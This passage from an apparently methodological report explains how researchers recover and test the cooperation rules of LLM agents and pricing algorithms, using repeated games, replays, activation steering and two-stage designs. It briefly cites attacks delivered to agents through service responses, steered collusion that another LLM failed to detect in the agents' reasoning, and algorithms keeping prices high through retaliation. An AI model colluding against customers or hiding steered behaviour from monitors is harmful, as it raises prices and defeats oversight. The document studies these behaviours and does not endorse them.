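Anwar and Georgalos applied the method to GPT-5.2 and the people who played against it. Each participant played seven repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, and each game had an 80% chance of continuing after every round. The researchers reset the model between games. Some participants could chat with it before each game, some before every round and some not at all.

| Estimated share of GPT-5.2's play | No chat | Chat before each game | Chat before every round |
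|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 90% | 47% | 64% |
| Grim trigger | 8% | 43% | 0% |
| Always cooperate | 0% | 5% | 23% |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| Punish for two rounds | 2% | 5% | 0% |
| Rounds that followed a defection | 47% | 16% | 16% |

The estimated mistake rate was only 2% to 3%, so these candidates account for nearly every move. But the shares are hard to interpret because the AI partners were all copies of one model, so they can't be different types in the way that people are.

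Anwar and Georgalos attribute the changes between columns to the partners' behaviour, not to a change in the model's rule. They point out that GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its games in every condition. The partners' behaviour must matter, because only 16% of rounds in the two conditions with chat came after a defection. Some of those rounds can't distinguish tit-for-tat from grim trigger, because the two differ only once a partner returns to cooperation.

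But both strategies open with cooperation, so the opening moves can't show that the rule stayed the same. The conversation may have changed it. Participants and the AI together set out a grim-trigger rule in 10.4% of their statements when they chatted before each game, but in only 0.9% when they chatted before every round. The estimated share of grim trigger in the model's play was also much higher when the chat came before each game. GPT-5.2 may have been following the rule it had stated in the chat. Giving it the same sequences of moves with and without the conversation and comparing its replies would test this.

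The estimates for the participants need similar caution. When people chatted before every round, the share playing tit-for-tat was 40% with a human partner and zero with the AI, while the share cooperating unconditionally rose from 15% to 40%. Anwar and Georgalos summarise this as reciprocity towards people and unconditional cooperation towards the AI. But the rise in unconditional cooperation isn't statistically significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.062), and most of these people rarely had a defection to respond to. Anwar and Georgalos also warn that the shares describe play consistent with a strategy and don't cleanly identify what someone would do after a defection.

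### Questioning the agent outside the group

Counting and fitting both depend on the situations that happened to arise, but researchers can instead choose the situations. Romero and Rosokha (2023) distinguish between inferring players' strategies from their actions and asking for the strategies directly, which can be as simple as having players pick from a list. The table that participants filled in for Fischbacher and colleagues is an example of the strategy method, in which a player states a choice for every situation that might occur.

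An agent's decision rule is unusually easy to recover when the agent is a language model, because a researcher can write any history into the prompt, ask for the next move and repeat the question in fresh conversations. A person asked the same question fifty times would get bored or start trying to be consistent, but a model has no memory of its earlier answers unless the program supplies it. After three rounds of a two-player game with two moves, there are 4³ = 64 possible histories, so collecting fifty replies to each would take 3,200 calls. The replies directly estimate the agent's chance of cooperating after each history, including histories that never arise among cooperative agents.

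Testing an agent against a scripted opponent takes fewer calls because one game can create several useful situations. For example, the opponent might play C, D, C, C, D, C, C whatever the agent does.

| Agent's strategy | Its moves in rounds 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | C C C C C C C |
| Tit-for-tat | C C D C C D C |
| Punish for two rounds | C C D D C D D |
| Grim trigger | C C D D D D D |
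| Win-stay, lose-shift | C C D D D C C |

A single defection by the opponent would not have been enough to distinguish grim trigger from win-stay, lose-shift. Both keep defecting after the opponent goes back to cooperating, and their moves differ only after the opponent defects a second time.

An early study, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello's *Nicer than Humans*, had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play opponents that cooperated at random with a set probability. All three models are now obsolete, so the paper is more useful for its design than as evidence about current agents. The more recent *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* uses fixed strategies so that every model faces the same behaviour and can be compared with known strategies. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) enters models in a tournament with classical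 strategies and repeats each pairing 20 times. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) also uses the tournament format that made tit-for-tat famous.

An agent's tournament score depends on which opponents took part, so it doesn't reveal the agent's decision rule. For example, always defecting scores best against a field of unconditional cooperators. To recover the rule, researchers have to analyse the moves in each pairing.

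Differences between the test and ordinary play can also change an agent's decisions. One prompt from the comparison across providers specifies exactly ten rounds, which gives the model a reason to defect in the last one that it wouldn't have in a game with no announced end. Telling Llama 4 agents that their neighbours were human also substantially affected how they played. The safest prompt is therefore the one the agent receives in the simulation, with only the history changed.

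Asking an agent for its moves is also more reliable than asking it to describe its strategy. In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, when participants chatted before every round, people and the AI together kept 98% of their conditional promises to cooperate but carried out only 50% of their threats to punish. Someone who relied on the stated strategies would have greatly overestimated retaliation.

### Strategies written as code

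Researchers can inspect a coded agent's decision rule before the game starts. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked each LLM to describe a strategy in words and then turn that description into a Python program that takes the game's history and returns C or D. The LLM plays no part during the game, which makes it practical to simulate groups of hundreds of agents.

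The researchers used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They asked each model for either a "Collective" strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial" in the request, or a "Selfish" one, using words such as "opportunistic". They generated 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in total. The games were a public goods game, a shared-resource game and a collective-risk game, in which everyone benefits if at least half the group contributes. Players learned how many others had cooperated but not who they were.

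To compare the programs, Willis and colleagues ran each one against every possible history in a four-player game of seven rounds. Between zero and three opponents can cooperate in a round, so there are four possibilities per round and

1 + 4 + 4² + … + 4⁶ = 5,461

situations in which the program has to choose a move. They ran every history 30 times because some programs choose partly at random. The table shows the average cooperation rate across all the situations, for Collective and then Selfish strategies.

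| Model | Public goods | Collective risk | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% / 8% | 79% / 19% | 51% / 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 39% / 14% | 70% / 22% | 33% / 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 67% / 9% | 91% / 24% | 67% / 15% |

Instructions clearly affect the rules, but these averages mostly reflect the final round, which accounts for 4,096 of the 5,461 situations (75%) and in which Selfish strategies almost always defect. In the public goods game, Gemini's Selfish strategies cooperated far more than the other models' in every round except the last, yet the rates in the table are only 5 or 6 points apart. In groups made up entirely of Selfish strategies, Gemini's still did well, while GPT's did almost as badly as the game allows.

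The Collective strategies also differed in when they cooperated. In the public goods game, Gemini's were closest to "cooperate if all three opponents did", while Claude's and GPT's were closer to "cooperate if at least one did". In the shared-resource game, the programs seemed to respond mainly to the remaining stock rather than to the other players. In the same game, the word "collective" led all three models to produce strategies closer to the Selfish set than its supposed synonyms did.

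Willis and colleagues then simulated users who copied the model and attitude of higher-earning users. In groups of 64, Selfish strategies took over in all three games, and welfare fell to between 4% and 23% on a scale from the worst possible outcome (0%) to the best (100%). In groups of four, welfare stayed between 57% and 91%.

One of the sample programs, a "benevolent" GPT strategy for the public goods game, cooperates in the first round and then continues only if at least half the group, including itself, cooperated in the previous round. In a group of 32 copies and 32 agents that always defect, the copies cooperate in all 20 rounds. With 31 copies and 33 defectors, the copies cooperate once and never again, because none will resume until at least half the group has cooperated. This threshold is visible in the code, but a test with too few or too many defectors could easily miss it.

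Comments in the code are less reliable. In one Selfish program by Gemini, the comments describe the strategy as inspired by win-stay, lose-shift. After defecting, however, the program does nearly the reverse, defecting again if few others cooperated and often switching to cooperation if many did. Willis and colleagues checked that every program ran but deliberately kept those with faulty strategic logic, so a program may not carry out the strategy the model described.

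The main limitation is that the code is the decision rule only for an agent that runs it. If a company deploys a language model that reads the history and chooses each move itself, the program that model wrote may not predict its moves well. Willis and colleagues chose this method partly because models can fail to notice even simple patterns, such as an opponent copying their moves. An agent that chooses move by move would still have that weakness. Giving the model and its program the same histories would show how often their moves differ.

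### Conditional cooperation without reciprocity

A recovered rule can describe every move correctly and still suggest the wrong reason for it. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin* (Ezaki, Horita and colleagues, 2016) shows that agents that only repeat actions that were rewarded can look like conditional cooperators.

Each agent compares its latest payoff with an aspiration level *A*, the payoff it finds satisfactory. A standard version of the calculation is

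*s* = tanh[*β*(payoff − *A*)]

which gives a satisfaction score between −1 and 1, and *β* sets how sensitive the agent is. If *q* was the agent's probability of making the move it just made, its probability of making that move again becomes

- *q* + (1 − *q*)*s* if *s* is positive or zero
- *q* + *qs* if *s* is negative

The partner's move doesn't appear anywhere. Suppose a very sensitive agent of this kind, with an aspiration level of 0.5, plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as in the invented run. After CC it earns 3 and keeps cooperating. After CD it earns 0 and switches to defection. After DC or DD it earns 5 or 1, both satisfactory, and keeps defecting. These responses match the four entries for grim trigger in the first table of this section. Ezaki and colleagues likewise found that learners showing conditional cooperation followed a noisy version of a grim-like rule.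 With an aspiration level of 2, the agent would be dissatisfied after DD and follow win-stay, lose-shift instead.

Changing the payoffs can distinguish this learner from an agent that punishes defection, whereas counting moves can't. Adding one point to every payoff leaves the dilemma unchanged, and an agent that responds only to its partner's moves behaves as before. But every outcome is now satisfactory to the learner, so it repeats its last move forever, even when its partner exploits it. A platform that paid all its agents a small bonus per round could therefore unintentionally stop such learners from retaliating.

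People can also produce the pattern for reasons other than reciprocity. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West reported in 2016 that participants in a public goods game divided into the same types when they played with computers, which can't benefit from anyone's generosity. People's behaviour with computers correlated with their behaviour with humans, and those who misunderstood how to earn the most tended to cooperate more. The standard comprehension questions didn't guarantee understanding. Some people who appear to match others out of fairness may therefore be confused about the payoffs.

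The schedule alone is therefore poor evidence of a motive. Some conditional cooperation may still reflect more than confusion, since the same person could match a computer by mistake and a human out of fairness. For an LLM agent, a comparable test would keep the prompt and payoffs the same but state that the other players are programs whose earnings go to nobody. If the agent's schedule doesn't change, concern for the others' earnings is unlikely to explain it.

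### Testing the method on agents with known rules

It is difficult to tell when a method has recovered the wrong decision rule for a real person or a language model, because the true rule is unknown. For simulated agents, the true rule is known. *Simulating Cooperative Behaviors in a Subsistence Population* (Phelps, 2023) presents an agent-based model of a fishing community in the southern Philippines, run for 1,500 simulated years. The agents inherited separate tendencies to cooperate with relatives and with partners who had helped them. Over the generations, evolution strengthened cooperation with relatives and weakened reciprocity.

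Phelps then analysed the simulated resource transfers with statistical models that anthropologists often use on field data. These models detected reciprocity and help for those in need, but no cooperation directed at relatives. An anthropologist with the same records from a real village might have concluded that kinship didn't matter. More complex models were better at separating influences on different levels of the decision, such as whether to give and how much.

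Phelps suggests two possible explanations for the failure. Relatives may also exchange help often, leading a statistical model to credit reciprocity with an effect of kinship, or such models may be generally unable to tell the two apart. A rising tendency to help relatives also doesn't guarantee that such help made up a large part of all transfers. The simulation didn't fully reproduce the real community's cooperation either, so it doesn't establish that field studies have made this mistake.

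Anyone who plans to recover rules from LLM agents should run a similar test first:

1. Write agents whose rules are known, including some rules that aren't on the list of candidates, and let them make occasional mistakes.
2. Have them play the same number of rounds, against the same kinds of partners, as the agents in the study.
3. Apply the planned analysis to their traces.
4. Record which rules it recovers, which it confuses and how often.

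A rough calculation can reveal a bad design. Suppose each agent plays seven games of five rounds with partners that defect in 2% of rounds. A defection in the last round of a game can't affect later moves, so a defection would be informative in only 28 rounds per agent. The chance that none occurs in those rounds is 0.98²⁸, or 57%, so for most agents, tit-for-tat and unconditional cooperation would produce the same record. Adding agents would improve the estimate of how common each rule is but leave most individuals unclassified, whereas scripting one defection early in each game would give every agent something to respond to.

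In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) had human participants specify their strategies, then tested whether statistical methods could recover those strategies from round-by-round choices. The methods did so fairly well, but only under certain conditions. Most participants chose one of three simple strategies (always defect, tit-for-tat or grim trigger), which helps a method that works from a short list of candidate strategies.

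LLM agents may follow less familiar rules than people do, so validating the method on people isn't enough. The programs that Willis and colleagues collected would be a harder test. Language models wrote them, their rules are fully known, and many use thresholds, random choices or special last-round behaviour, which the standard list of strategies lacks.

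## Changing one agent while the population stays fixed

Recovering an agent's decision rule does not show what causes it. The cause might be the language model the agent runs on, a sentence in its prompt, or what its partners did, and reading the trace rarely settles which. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, give an example from an agent-safety benchmark. In 84.6% of the tasks, the attack was delivered through a service's response, so the fact that 84.9% of successful attacks reached the agent that way is little evidence that agents trust such responses too much.

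A more reliable method is to go back to a point in a finished run, change one agent, and let the run continue:

1. Save the complete state of the run at some round, including every agent's memory, the points so far, any shared resource and the state of the random-number generator.
2. Restore that state twice, and change one agent in one of the copies.
3. Continue both copies with the same random draws.
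4. Compare them, and repeat from many saved states.

The run without the change is the matched baseline, which is identical except for the one thing being tested. The population stays fixed, meaning that the other agents keep their models, prompts and rules. The researcher can still let them react to the changed agent, and this choice can reverse the result.

Suppose agents A and B both play tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma from the start of this report, and B defects by mistake in round 2. From then on they take turns retaliating. The researcher restores the state after round 2 and changes A so that it defects only after two defections in a row. Over the next ten rounds:

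| | A cooperates | B cooperates | A's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 times | 5 times | 25 |
| A changed, B repeats its recorded moves | 10 times | 5 times | 15 |
| A changed, B free to react | 10 times | 10 times | 30 |

Forgiveness earns A 5 points because B stops retaliating, but when B's moves are copied from the record, A seems to lose 10 points by forgiving. *Bias Cascade* (2026) similarly argues that the conditions in experiments on simulated groups should differ in only one respect at the start, but that holding later changes fixed can block the effect the researcher wants to measure. Repeating B's recorded moves is still useful for comparing how the old and new versions of A respond to the same history.

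Using the same random draws removes much of the luck from the comparison. If σ² is the variance of the outcome between runs and *r* is the correlation between the two copies, the difference between them has variance

2σ²(1 − *r*)

With *r* = 0.9, ten matched pairs are as precise as a hundred unmatched ones. But the two runs in a pair can easily stop using the same random numbers for the same agents. If all agents draw from one sequence and the changed agent uses one more number than before, every agent after it gets a different number. Giving each agent its own sequence, and a separate one to the procedure that pairs agents, prevents this.

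### Checking the replay

Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested whether saved states replay correctly, using a scripted agent with no language model in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random. They restored identical copies of 24 states into programs that started from the same random seed. The copies agreed with one another in all 24 states, but they differed from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the program's position in its random sequence, and restoring that position as well removed every difference.

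Comparing replays only with each other would have missed the fault, and so would comparing final scores, which were the same throughout. A researcher should therefore compare an unchanged replay with the original run, step by step. *ReplayRCA* (2026) describes a strict version of this check, which re-executes every recorded action and confirms that each observation matches the original before changing anything.

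Language models add randomness of their own. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this randomness in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, using the game Werewolf. In their version, seven players, two of them secretly werewolves, discuss whom to vote out. The researchers ran 30 games and saved the state at the start of each day. They then replayed each day, rewriting one player's messages in simpler, similar or more elaborate language while keeping the content. To keep the replays as close as possible to the original games, they reused the stored replies up to the first rewritten message.

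When the researchers replayed the game without rewriting anything, 14.2% of the other players' votes still differed from the original. With simpler language, 16.3% differed, so the estimated effect of the wording was 2.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 4.8). Without the unchanged replays, someone might have attributed all 16.3% to the wording. The share of changed votes was 4.2 points higher with simpler language than with a neutral paraphrase, but this difference was no longer significant after correction for the 15 comparisons.

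Exact replay may be impossible when a company hosts the model, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp couldn't achieve it with the one hosted service they tried. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) adds that hidden state, irreversible actions and changing outside services also limit what a replay can restore. Without exact replay, the researcher has to continue each version, original and altered, many times and compare averages. *ReplayRCA* uses five continuations per version and puts the agent's original action through the same restoring and restarting as the altered one. Five are far too few to measure a modest effect from a single state. If an agent cooperates about half the time, reliably detecting a change of 10 percentage points in one decision takes roughly 400 continuations of each version, though a researcher can spread these over many saved states.

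### What to change

Replacing an agent's model while keeping its prompt and memory tests whether the model matters, but doesn't identify which of its abilities or habits is responsible. Curvo and colleagues' mixed fishing groups have this limitation because GPT-4o-mini differs from DeepSeek-V3 in many ways besides how much it fishes.

Changes to the prompt or memory can be narrower, such as deleting one sentence about teamwork. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment by Jiayuan Liu and colleagues that replaced rounds in an 80-round history with invented records of cooperation. One model's cooperation rate rose from 6.9% to 97.4%, and weaker models' rates rose less. A single-agent test would alter one agent's memory this way while all the others kept their true memories.

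A researcher can also change what an agent observes, for instance by reporting a defection that never happened. The report has to look as though it came from the usual source. In another experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models explicitly corrected a false claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when the identical words came from a user, a tool or a memory instead of the model's own reasoning. The report also has to be consistent with everything else the agent can see. If an agent reads that nobody has overfished when the lake is nearly empty, it is in a situation that would never arise in a real run, and its reaction may not reveal much about its ordinary behaviour.

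Small changes in wording can have erratic effects. In a lottery game from *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026), calling an agent "barely risky" had no effect on its choices, while "slightly risky" made it take extreme risks. Changing the model's internal activations shifted its behavior more smoothly.

### Steering cooperation from inside the model

A language model processes text in layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations. To find a direction that corresponds to a trait such as altruism, researchers typically record activations under prompts that encourage the trait and prompts that discourage it, and subtract one average from the other. They then add a multiple of the difference while the model writes its reply:

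*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the original list of activations in one layer, *v* is the direction, and *α* sets the strength. The prompt and everything about the other agents stay the same.

Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*, came close to the one-agent experiment. They steered a 12-billion-parameter model, Mistral-Nemo, towards agreeableness and had it play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against scripted partners. These are median rates:

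| What the agent does | Unsteered | Steered towards agreeableness |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates with a partner that always defects | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Cooperates when a random partner returns to cooperation | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Defects in response to a random partner's defection | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The scripted partners couldn't respond to the agent, so the differences come from the agent's own rule. Steering made it more cooperative mainly by making it less willing to retaliate, which also made it easier to exploit.

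When Ong and colleagues steered both players towards agreeableness, the pair served 60% fewer years in prison (the game's payoff) than an unsteered pair. Over ten rounds, a pair serves 20 years if both players always cooperate and 60 if both always defect. A 60% reduction is therefore possible only if the unsteered pair served at least 50 years, so the unsteered players both cooperated in at most a quarter of the rounds. Because both players were steered, this result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each player's own steering and how much from its partner's.

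Other experiments offer finer control over single decisions. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) found a direction in Llama-3-8B that could move its probability of cooperating anywhere from 0% to 92.5%, compared with 39.3% without intervention, while its text stayed fluent. But when they repeated the search on new prompts, they found an almost unrelated direction that had little effect under the same test. They also measured these probabilities on single decisions after invented histories, so the results don't show how a partner would have reacted over a whole game.

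Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, derived a steering direction from a game in which the model divides money with a stranger, then applied it to other games. In the Trust Game, Llama-3.1-8B invested 16.4% of its money without steering, 43.2% when steered towards generosity and 2.8% when steered towards selfishness. Contributions to a public good moved the same way. Answers to three arithmetic puzzles barely changed, which makes it less likely that steering just raises or lowers every number the model gives.

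Researchers need to measure the steered agent's moves, not its tone. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) steered Qwen 2.5-7B towards altruism, which raised its giving from $15 to $55 out of $100. But when they steered it towards forgiveness in a Trust Game with a partner that had betrayed it, the model sounded more forgiving and sent less money. Steering can also change an agent's behaviour without showing in its text. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) steered pricing agents towards collusion or competition, and another LLM could not detect the steering in their reasoning.

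These results show that steering along a direction can change cooperation, but cooperation in an unsteered run may have a different cause. A stronger test would hold a cooperating agent's activations along that direction at a neutral level and check whether the agent stops cooperating. Both tests require access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't run them on models that companies offer only as a service.

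### Why ordinary treatment effects fail

An ordinary experiment gives a treatment to some subjects at random and compares them with the rest. Manzo and Sage (2024), in *Perspectives on Causality*, explain that this comparison relies on the assumption that one subject's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Statisticians call such an effect interference. Manzo and Sage cite Michael Sobel's remark that interference is the norm where behaviour depends on social interaction. Simulations of cooperation exist largely to study such interaction.

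In the earlier reputation example, each agent cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.8*s* − 0.1*R*, where *R* is 1 if it tracks reputations and *s* is the share of its population that does. If a researcher makes a random half of a population track reputations, the trackers cooperate 50% of the time and the others 60%. The usual estimate, which is the difference between the two groups, is that tracking lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points. But the non-trackers' rate is a poor estimate of cooperation in a population without tracking, because they respond to the trackers around them. With no trackers, every agent would cooperate only 20% of the time.

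In 2008, the biostatisticians Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran defined four separate effects for such cases. Their main application was vaccines, which also protect people who don't receive them. Write *Y*(*R*, *s*) for the average cooperation of agents with trait *R* in a population where a share *s* has the trait, and *Y*(*s*) for the average over everyone. Raising the share of trackers from 0 to 0.8 gives:

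| Effect | Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | *Y*(1, 0.8) − *Y*(0, 0.8) | 0.74 − 0.84 | −0.10 |
| Spillover | *Y*(0, 0.8) − *Y*(0, 0) | 0.84 − 0.20 | +0.64 |
| Total | *Y*(1, 0.8) − *Y*(0, 0) | 0.74 − 0.20 | +0.54 |
| Overall | *Y*(0.8) − *Y*(0) | 0.76 − 0.20 | +0.56 |

The direct effect is what an agent's own tracking does to its cooperation while the share stays at 0.8. The spillover effect is the change for an agent that never tracks, when the others start to. An agent that starts tracking along with the others experiences both, so the total effect is their sum. The overall effect compares whole populations, in which only 80% of agents experience the direct effect:

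overall = spillover + 0.8 × direct = 0.64 − 0.08 = 0.56

Replaying a run with one agent changed estimates the direct effect. It can also detect the effect on the other agents, but in a large population that effect is tiny (making one agent in a thousand a tracker raises *s* by 0.001). Scaling it up to 80% of the population isn't safe, because agents may respond little until there are many trackers.

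### Randomising in two stages

Hudgens and Halloran's design estimates all four effects by randomising twice. With 40 populations of 100 agents, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Randomly choose 20 populations to have no trackers and 20 to have 80.
2. In each population that gets trackers, randomly choose which 80 agents they are.

Comparing trackers with non-trackers in the second group of populations gives the direct effect. Comparing those non-trackers with the agents in the first group gives the spillover effect. Without the first stage, the two groups of populations might differ in some other way, such as one running on a better model. Without the second, the agents that track might be unusual, for instance because the researcher gave the trait to those with the best memories.

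A researcher can't measure the direct effect of becoming the first tracker from a population with no trackers. To learn how the direct effect changes with the share of trackers, the researcher would use several intermediate shares, such as 20%, 50% and 80%.

Manzo and Sage point out that two-stage designs depend on further assumptions that are hard to test. One is that populations don't influence each other. This is doubtful for neighbouring towns but easy to ensure in a simulation, if the populations don't share a memory store or a message board. In a simulation, the researcher can also run the same starting population under both shares, which is impossible in a vaccine trial. The position of the treated agents may matter too. On a network with hubs, 80 trackers that include the hubs could have a different effect from 80 that don't, and the design gives the average over random placements.

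### How many observations there are

Forty populations of 100 agents provide far fewer than 4,000 independent observations, because agents in the same run share a history. One early defection can lower cooperation for all of them. Li and colleagues therefore treated each game of Werewolf as one unit, although they had thousands of replays. *Bias Cascade* likewise treats the whole group or sequence of interactions as one unit.

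Let *ρ* be the fraction of the variance in agents' cooperation that lies between runs. If σ² now stands for the variance among agents and a run has *n* of them, the run's average has variance

(σ²/*n*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance. For 100 agents and *ρ* = 0.2, it is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8, so the 100 agents provide as much information about the average as 100/20.8, or about 5, independent ones. Adding agents to a run would hardly help, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*ρ*, which is 5. It helps much more to put the same effort into additional runs, since ten runs of 100 agents are equivalent to about 48 independent agents, and fifty runs of 20 agents to about 208, if *ρ* is the same in the smaller groups.

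This penalty applies to comparisons between populations, and so to the spillover, total and overall effects. A direct effect is a difference between agents in the same run, so anything they all share cancels out. Finding out whether the direct effect varies between histories still takes several runs.

Copies of one model also share errors, which more runs won't reveal. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos had three larger models (Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B) play 50-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves. Asked for a move without reasoning, all three cooperated in every round of all ten runs. When the researchers renamed Cooperate and Defect as Circle and Square, cooperation rates fell to between 36% and 52%. A researcher has to sample different wordings to support a claim about how these models handle the dilemma in general, and different models to support a claim about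 language models in general.

### The donor game and the transplant test

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) compared whole populations of three now-outdated models. In its donor game, agents start with 10 units, and each round a donor gives up some units and the recipient gets twice as many. Donors see what the recipient gave in its previous turn as donor, and a little about earlier partners. After 12 rounds, the richest six of the 12 agents survive, and six new agents write their own strategies after reading the survivors'. This continues for ten generations.

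On average, populations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous over the generations, while those of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash did not. The strength of this evidence depends on what one counts as an observation.

| Unit | Number per model |
|---|---|
| Donation decisions | 7,200 |
| Agents | 330 |
| Generations | 50 |
| Runs | 5 |

The agents in a generation play with one another, and each generation inherits strategies from the one before, so only the five runs of each model are independent. Cooperation rose sharply in three of the five Claude runs and in none of the GPT-4o runs. If the two models were no different, all three successes would still be Claude runs about one time in twelve. The agents' resources contain more information than this count, and the gap in average resources was large, so the models probably did differ. A Claude run cost only $10.21, so fifty runs, enough to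 settle the question, would have cost about $500.

Vallinder and Hughes also suggest that a population needs a certain level of generosity at the start. Average donations in the first generation were 50%, 53% and 54% in the successful Claude runs and 44% and 47% in the other two. If starting generosity had no effect, there would still be a one-in-ten chance that the three most generous starts were the three successes. Setting the first generation's donations to 45% in some runs and 55% in others would test the idea directly.

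At best, the comparison supports a claim about populations made up of a single model, under these prompts. It can't identify the cause, for which Vallinder and Hughes consider three possible explanations. Claude agents may start out more generous, Claude populations may be better at withholding donations from free riders, or new Claude agents may revise the strategies they inherit to be more generous. They note that rigorously testing the third explanation would require comparing new agents against a fixed background population, which they leave to future work.

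A transplant test would save one Claude population and one GPT-4o population at the same generation and replace a single agent in each, once with a new Claude agent and once with a new GPT-4o agent. If the new Claude agent gives more than the new GPT-4o agent in both populations, at least part of the difference in giving comes from the agent itself. If both new agents give a lot among Claude agents and little among GPT-4o agents, the difference comes mostly from how the other agents behave. Showing both models the same inherited strategies would isolate differences in how they revise them, and inserting the same scripted free rider into each population would show which population's agents withhold more from it.

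Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's later experiments amount to a transplant test in the Prisoner's Dilemma, with a population of two. They paired different models with each other as well as with copies of themselves. Converted from their measure of distance from equilibrium, the results without reasoning give these cooperation rates for the model in each row:

| | Partner is Llama-3-70B | Partner is Llama-3-8B |
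|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 100% | at most 5% |
| Llama-3-8B | at most 5% | about 2% |

Replacing an 8B agent with a 70B agent raises that agent's cooperation by at least 95 points if its partner is a 70B, but by at most 3 points if its partner is an 8B. Both are direct effects of the same substitution, yet a researcher who measured only one could not predict the other. The contrast was weaker and varied a lot between runs when the models reasoned step by step before choosing, so these figures hold only for agents that answer without reasoning first.

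## Forcing a deviation to test for retaliation between pricing algorithms

Cooperation between agents can harm people outside the group. If two shops both charge a high price, each gives up the customers it could win by undercutting the other, and all their customers pay more. Many firms now let software set their prices, and in simulations such programs often settle on high prices without exchanging messages. Economists call this collusion only if each seller keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation. Showing collusion therefore requires evidence about each algorithm's decision rule as well as the aggregate price.

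### The market and the learning algorithm

The best-known test for retaliation comes from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. In their main market, two firms sell similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. If the firms charge *p*₁ and *p*₂, firm 1 sells

e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) / [e^((2 − *p*₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − *p*₂)/0.25) + 1]

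so customers move gradually towards the cheaper product, and some buy neither. This makes the market a Prisoner's Dilemma with many possible prices.

| Prices | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 (competitive) | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Both charge 1.92 (monopoly) | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Firm 1 charges 1.66, firm 2 charges 1.92 | 0.41 | 0.20 |

Each firm uses Q-learning, a simple form of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the firms could have charged last period and a column for each of its 15 permitted prices, which makes 225 × 15 = 3,375 entries. An entry *Q*(*s*, *p*) estimates the total future profit from charging *p* in situation *s*, with each period's profit worth 5% less than the one before. After earning a profit π and arriving in situation *s*′, the algorithm updates the one entry it used:

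new *Q*(*s*, *p*) = (1 − *α*) × old *Q*(*s*, *p*) + *α* × [π + 0.95 × highest *Q* in *s*′]

Each algorithm picks nearly all prices at random at first, then experiments less and increasingly picks the price with the highest entry. Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 pairs and usually stopped each pair when neither algorithm's preferred price had changed in any situation for 100,000 periods.

They measured the outcome by the profit gain, which is 0 at competitive profits and 1 at monopoly profits:

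Δ = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

It averaged 85% in the main experiment and ranged from 70% to 90% across different learning rates and amounts of experimentation.

### One forced price cut

Calvano and colleagues then held the learned rules fixed and forced one algorithm to cut its price for a single period, to the price that earned the most against its rival's current price. In pairs that had settled at 1.78, the rival cut its own price by about 13% in response, to roughly 1.54. Both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven periods.

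At a price of 1.78, each firm earns 0.32 per period. A firm that cuts its price to 1.60 earns 0.36 for one period, but then loses more than the extra 0.04 because of the low prices that follow. Overall, the forced cut reduced the deviator's discounted profit by 3% to 4% and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The researchers chose when to cut, so they know the cut caused the rival's response. Recorded prices alone can't establish this, because two firms' prices may fall together for some other reason.

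The pricing rules that algorithms learn are usually too complicated to summarise, but *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) uses a market simple enough to interpret them. The most successful algorithms in that market learned win-stay, lose-shift. If one of two such algorithms cuts its price, both charge the low price in the next period and return to the high price in the period after, much as in the larger market.

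### Removing memory or concern for future profit

An algorithm can retaliate only if it has a memory of what happened last period. The threat of retaliation also works only on an algorithm that gives weight to future profit, since the gain from a price cut comes immediately and the punishment comes later. If retaliation keeps prices high, removing either the memory or the weight on future profit should therefore lower them.

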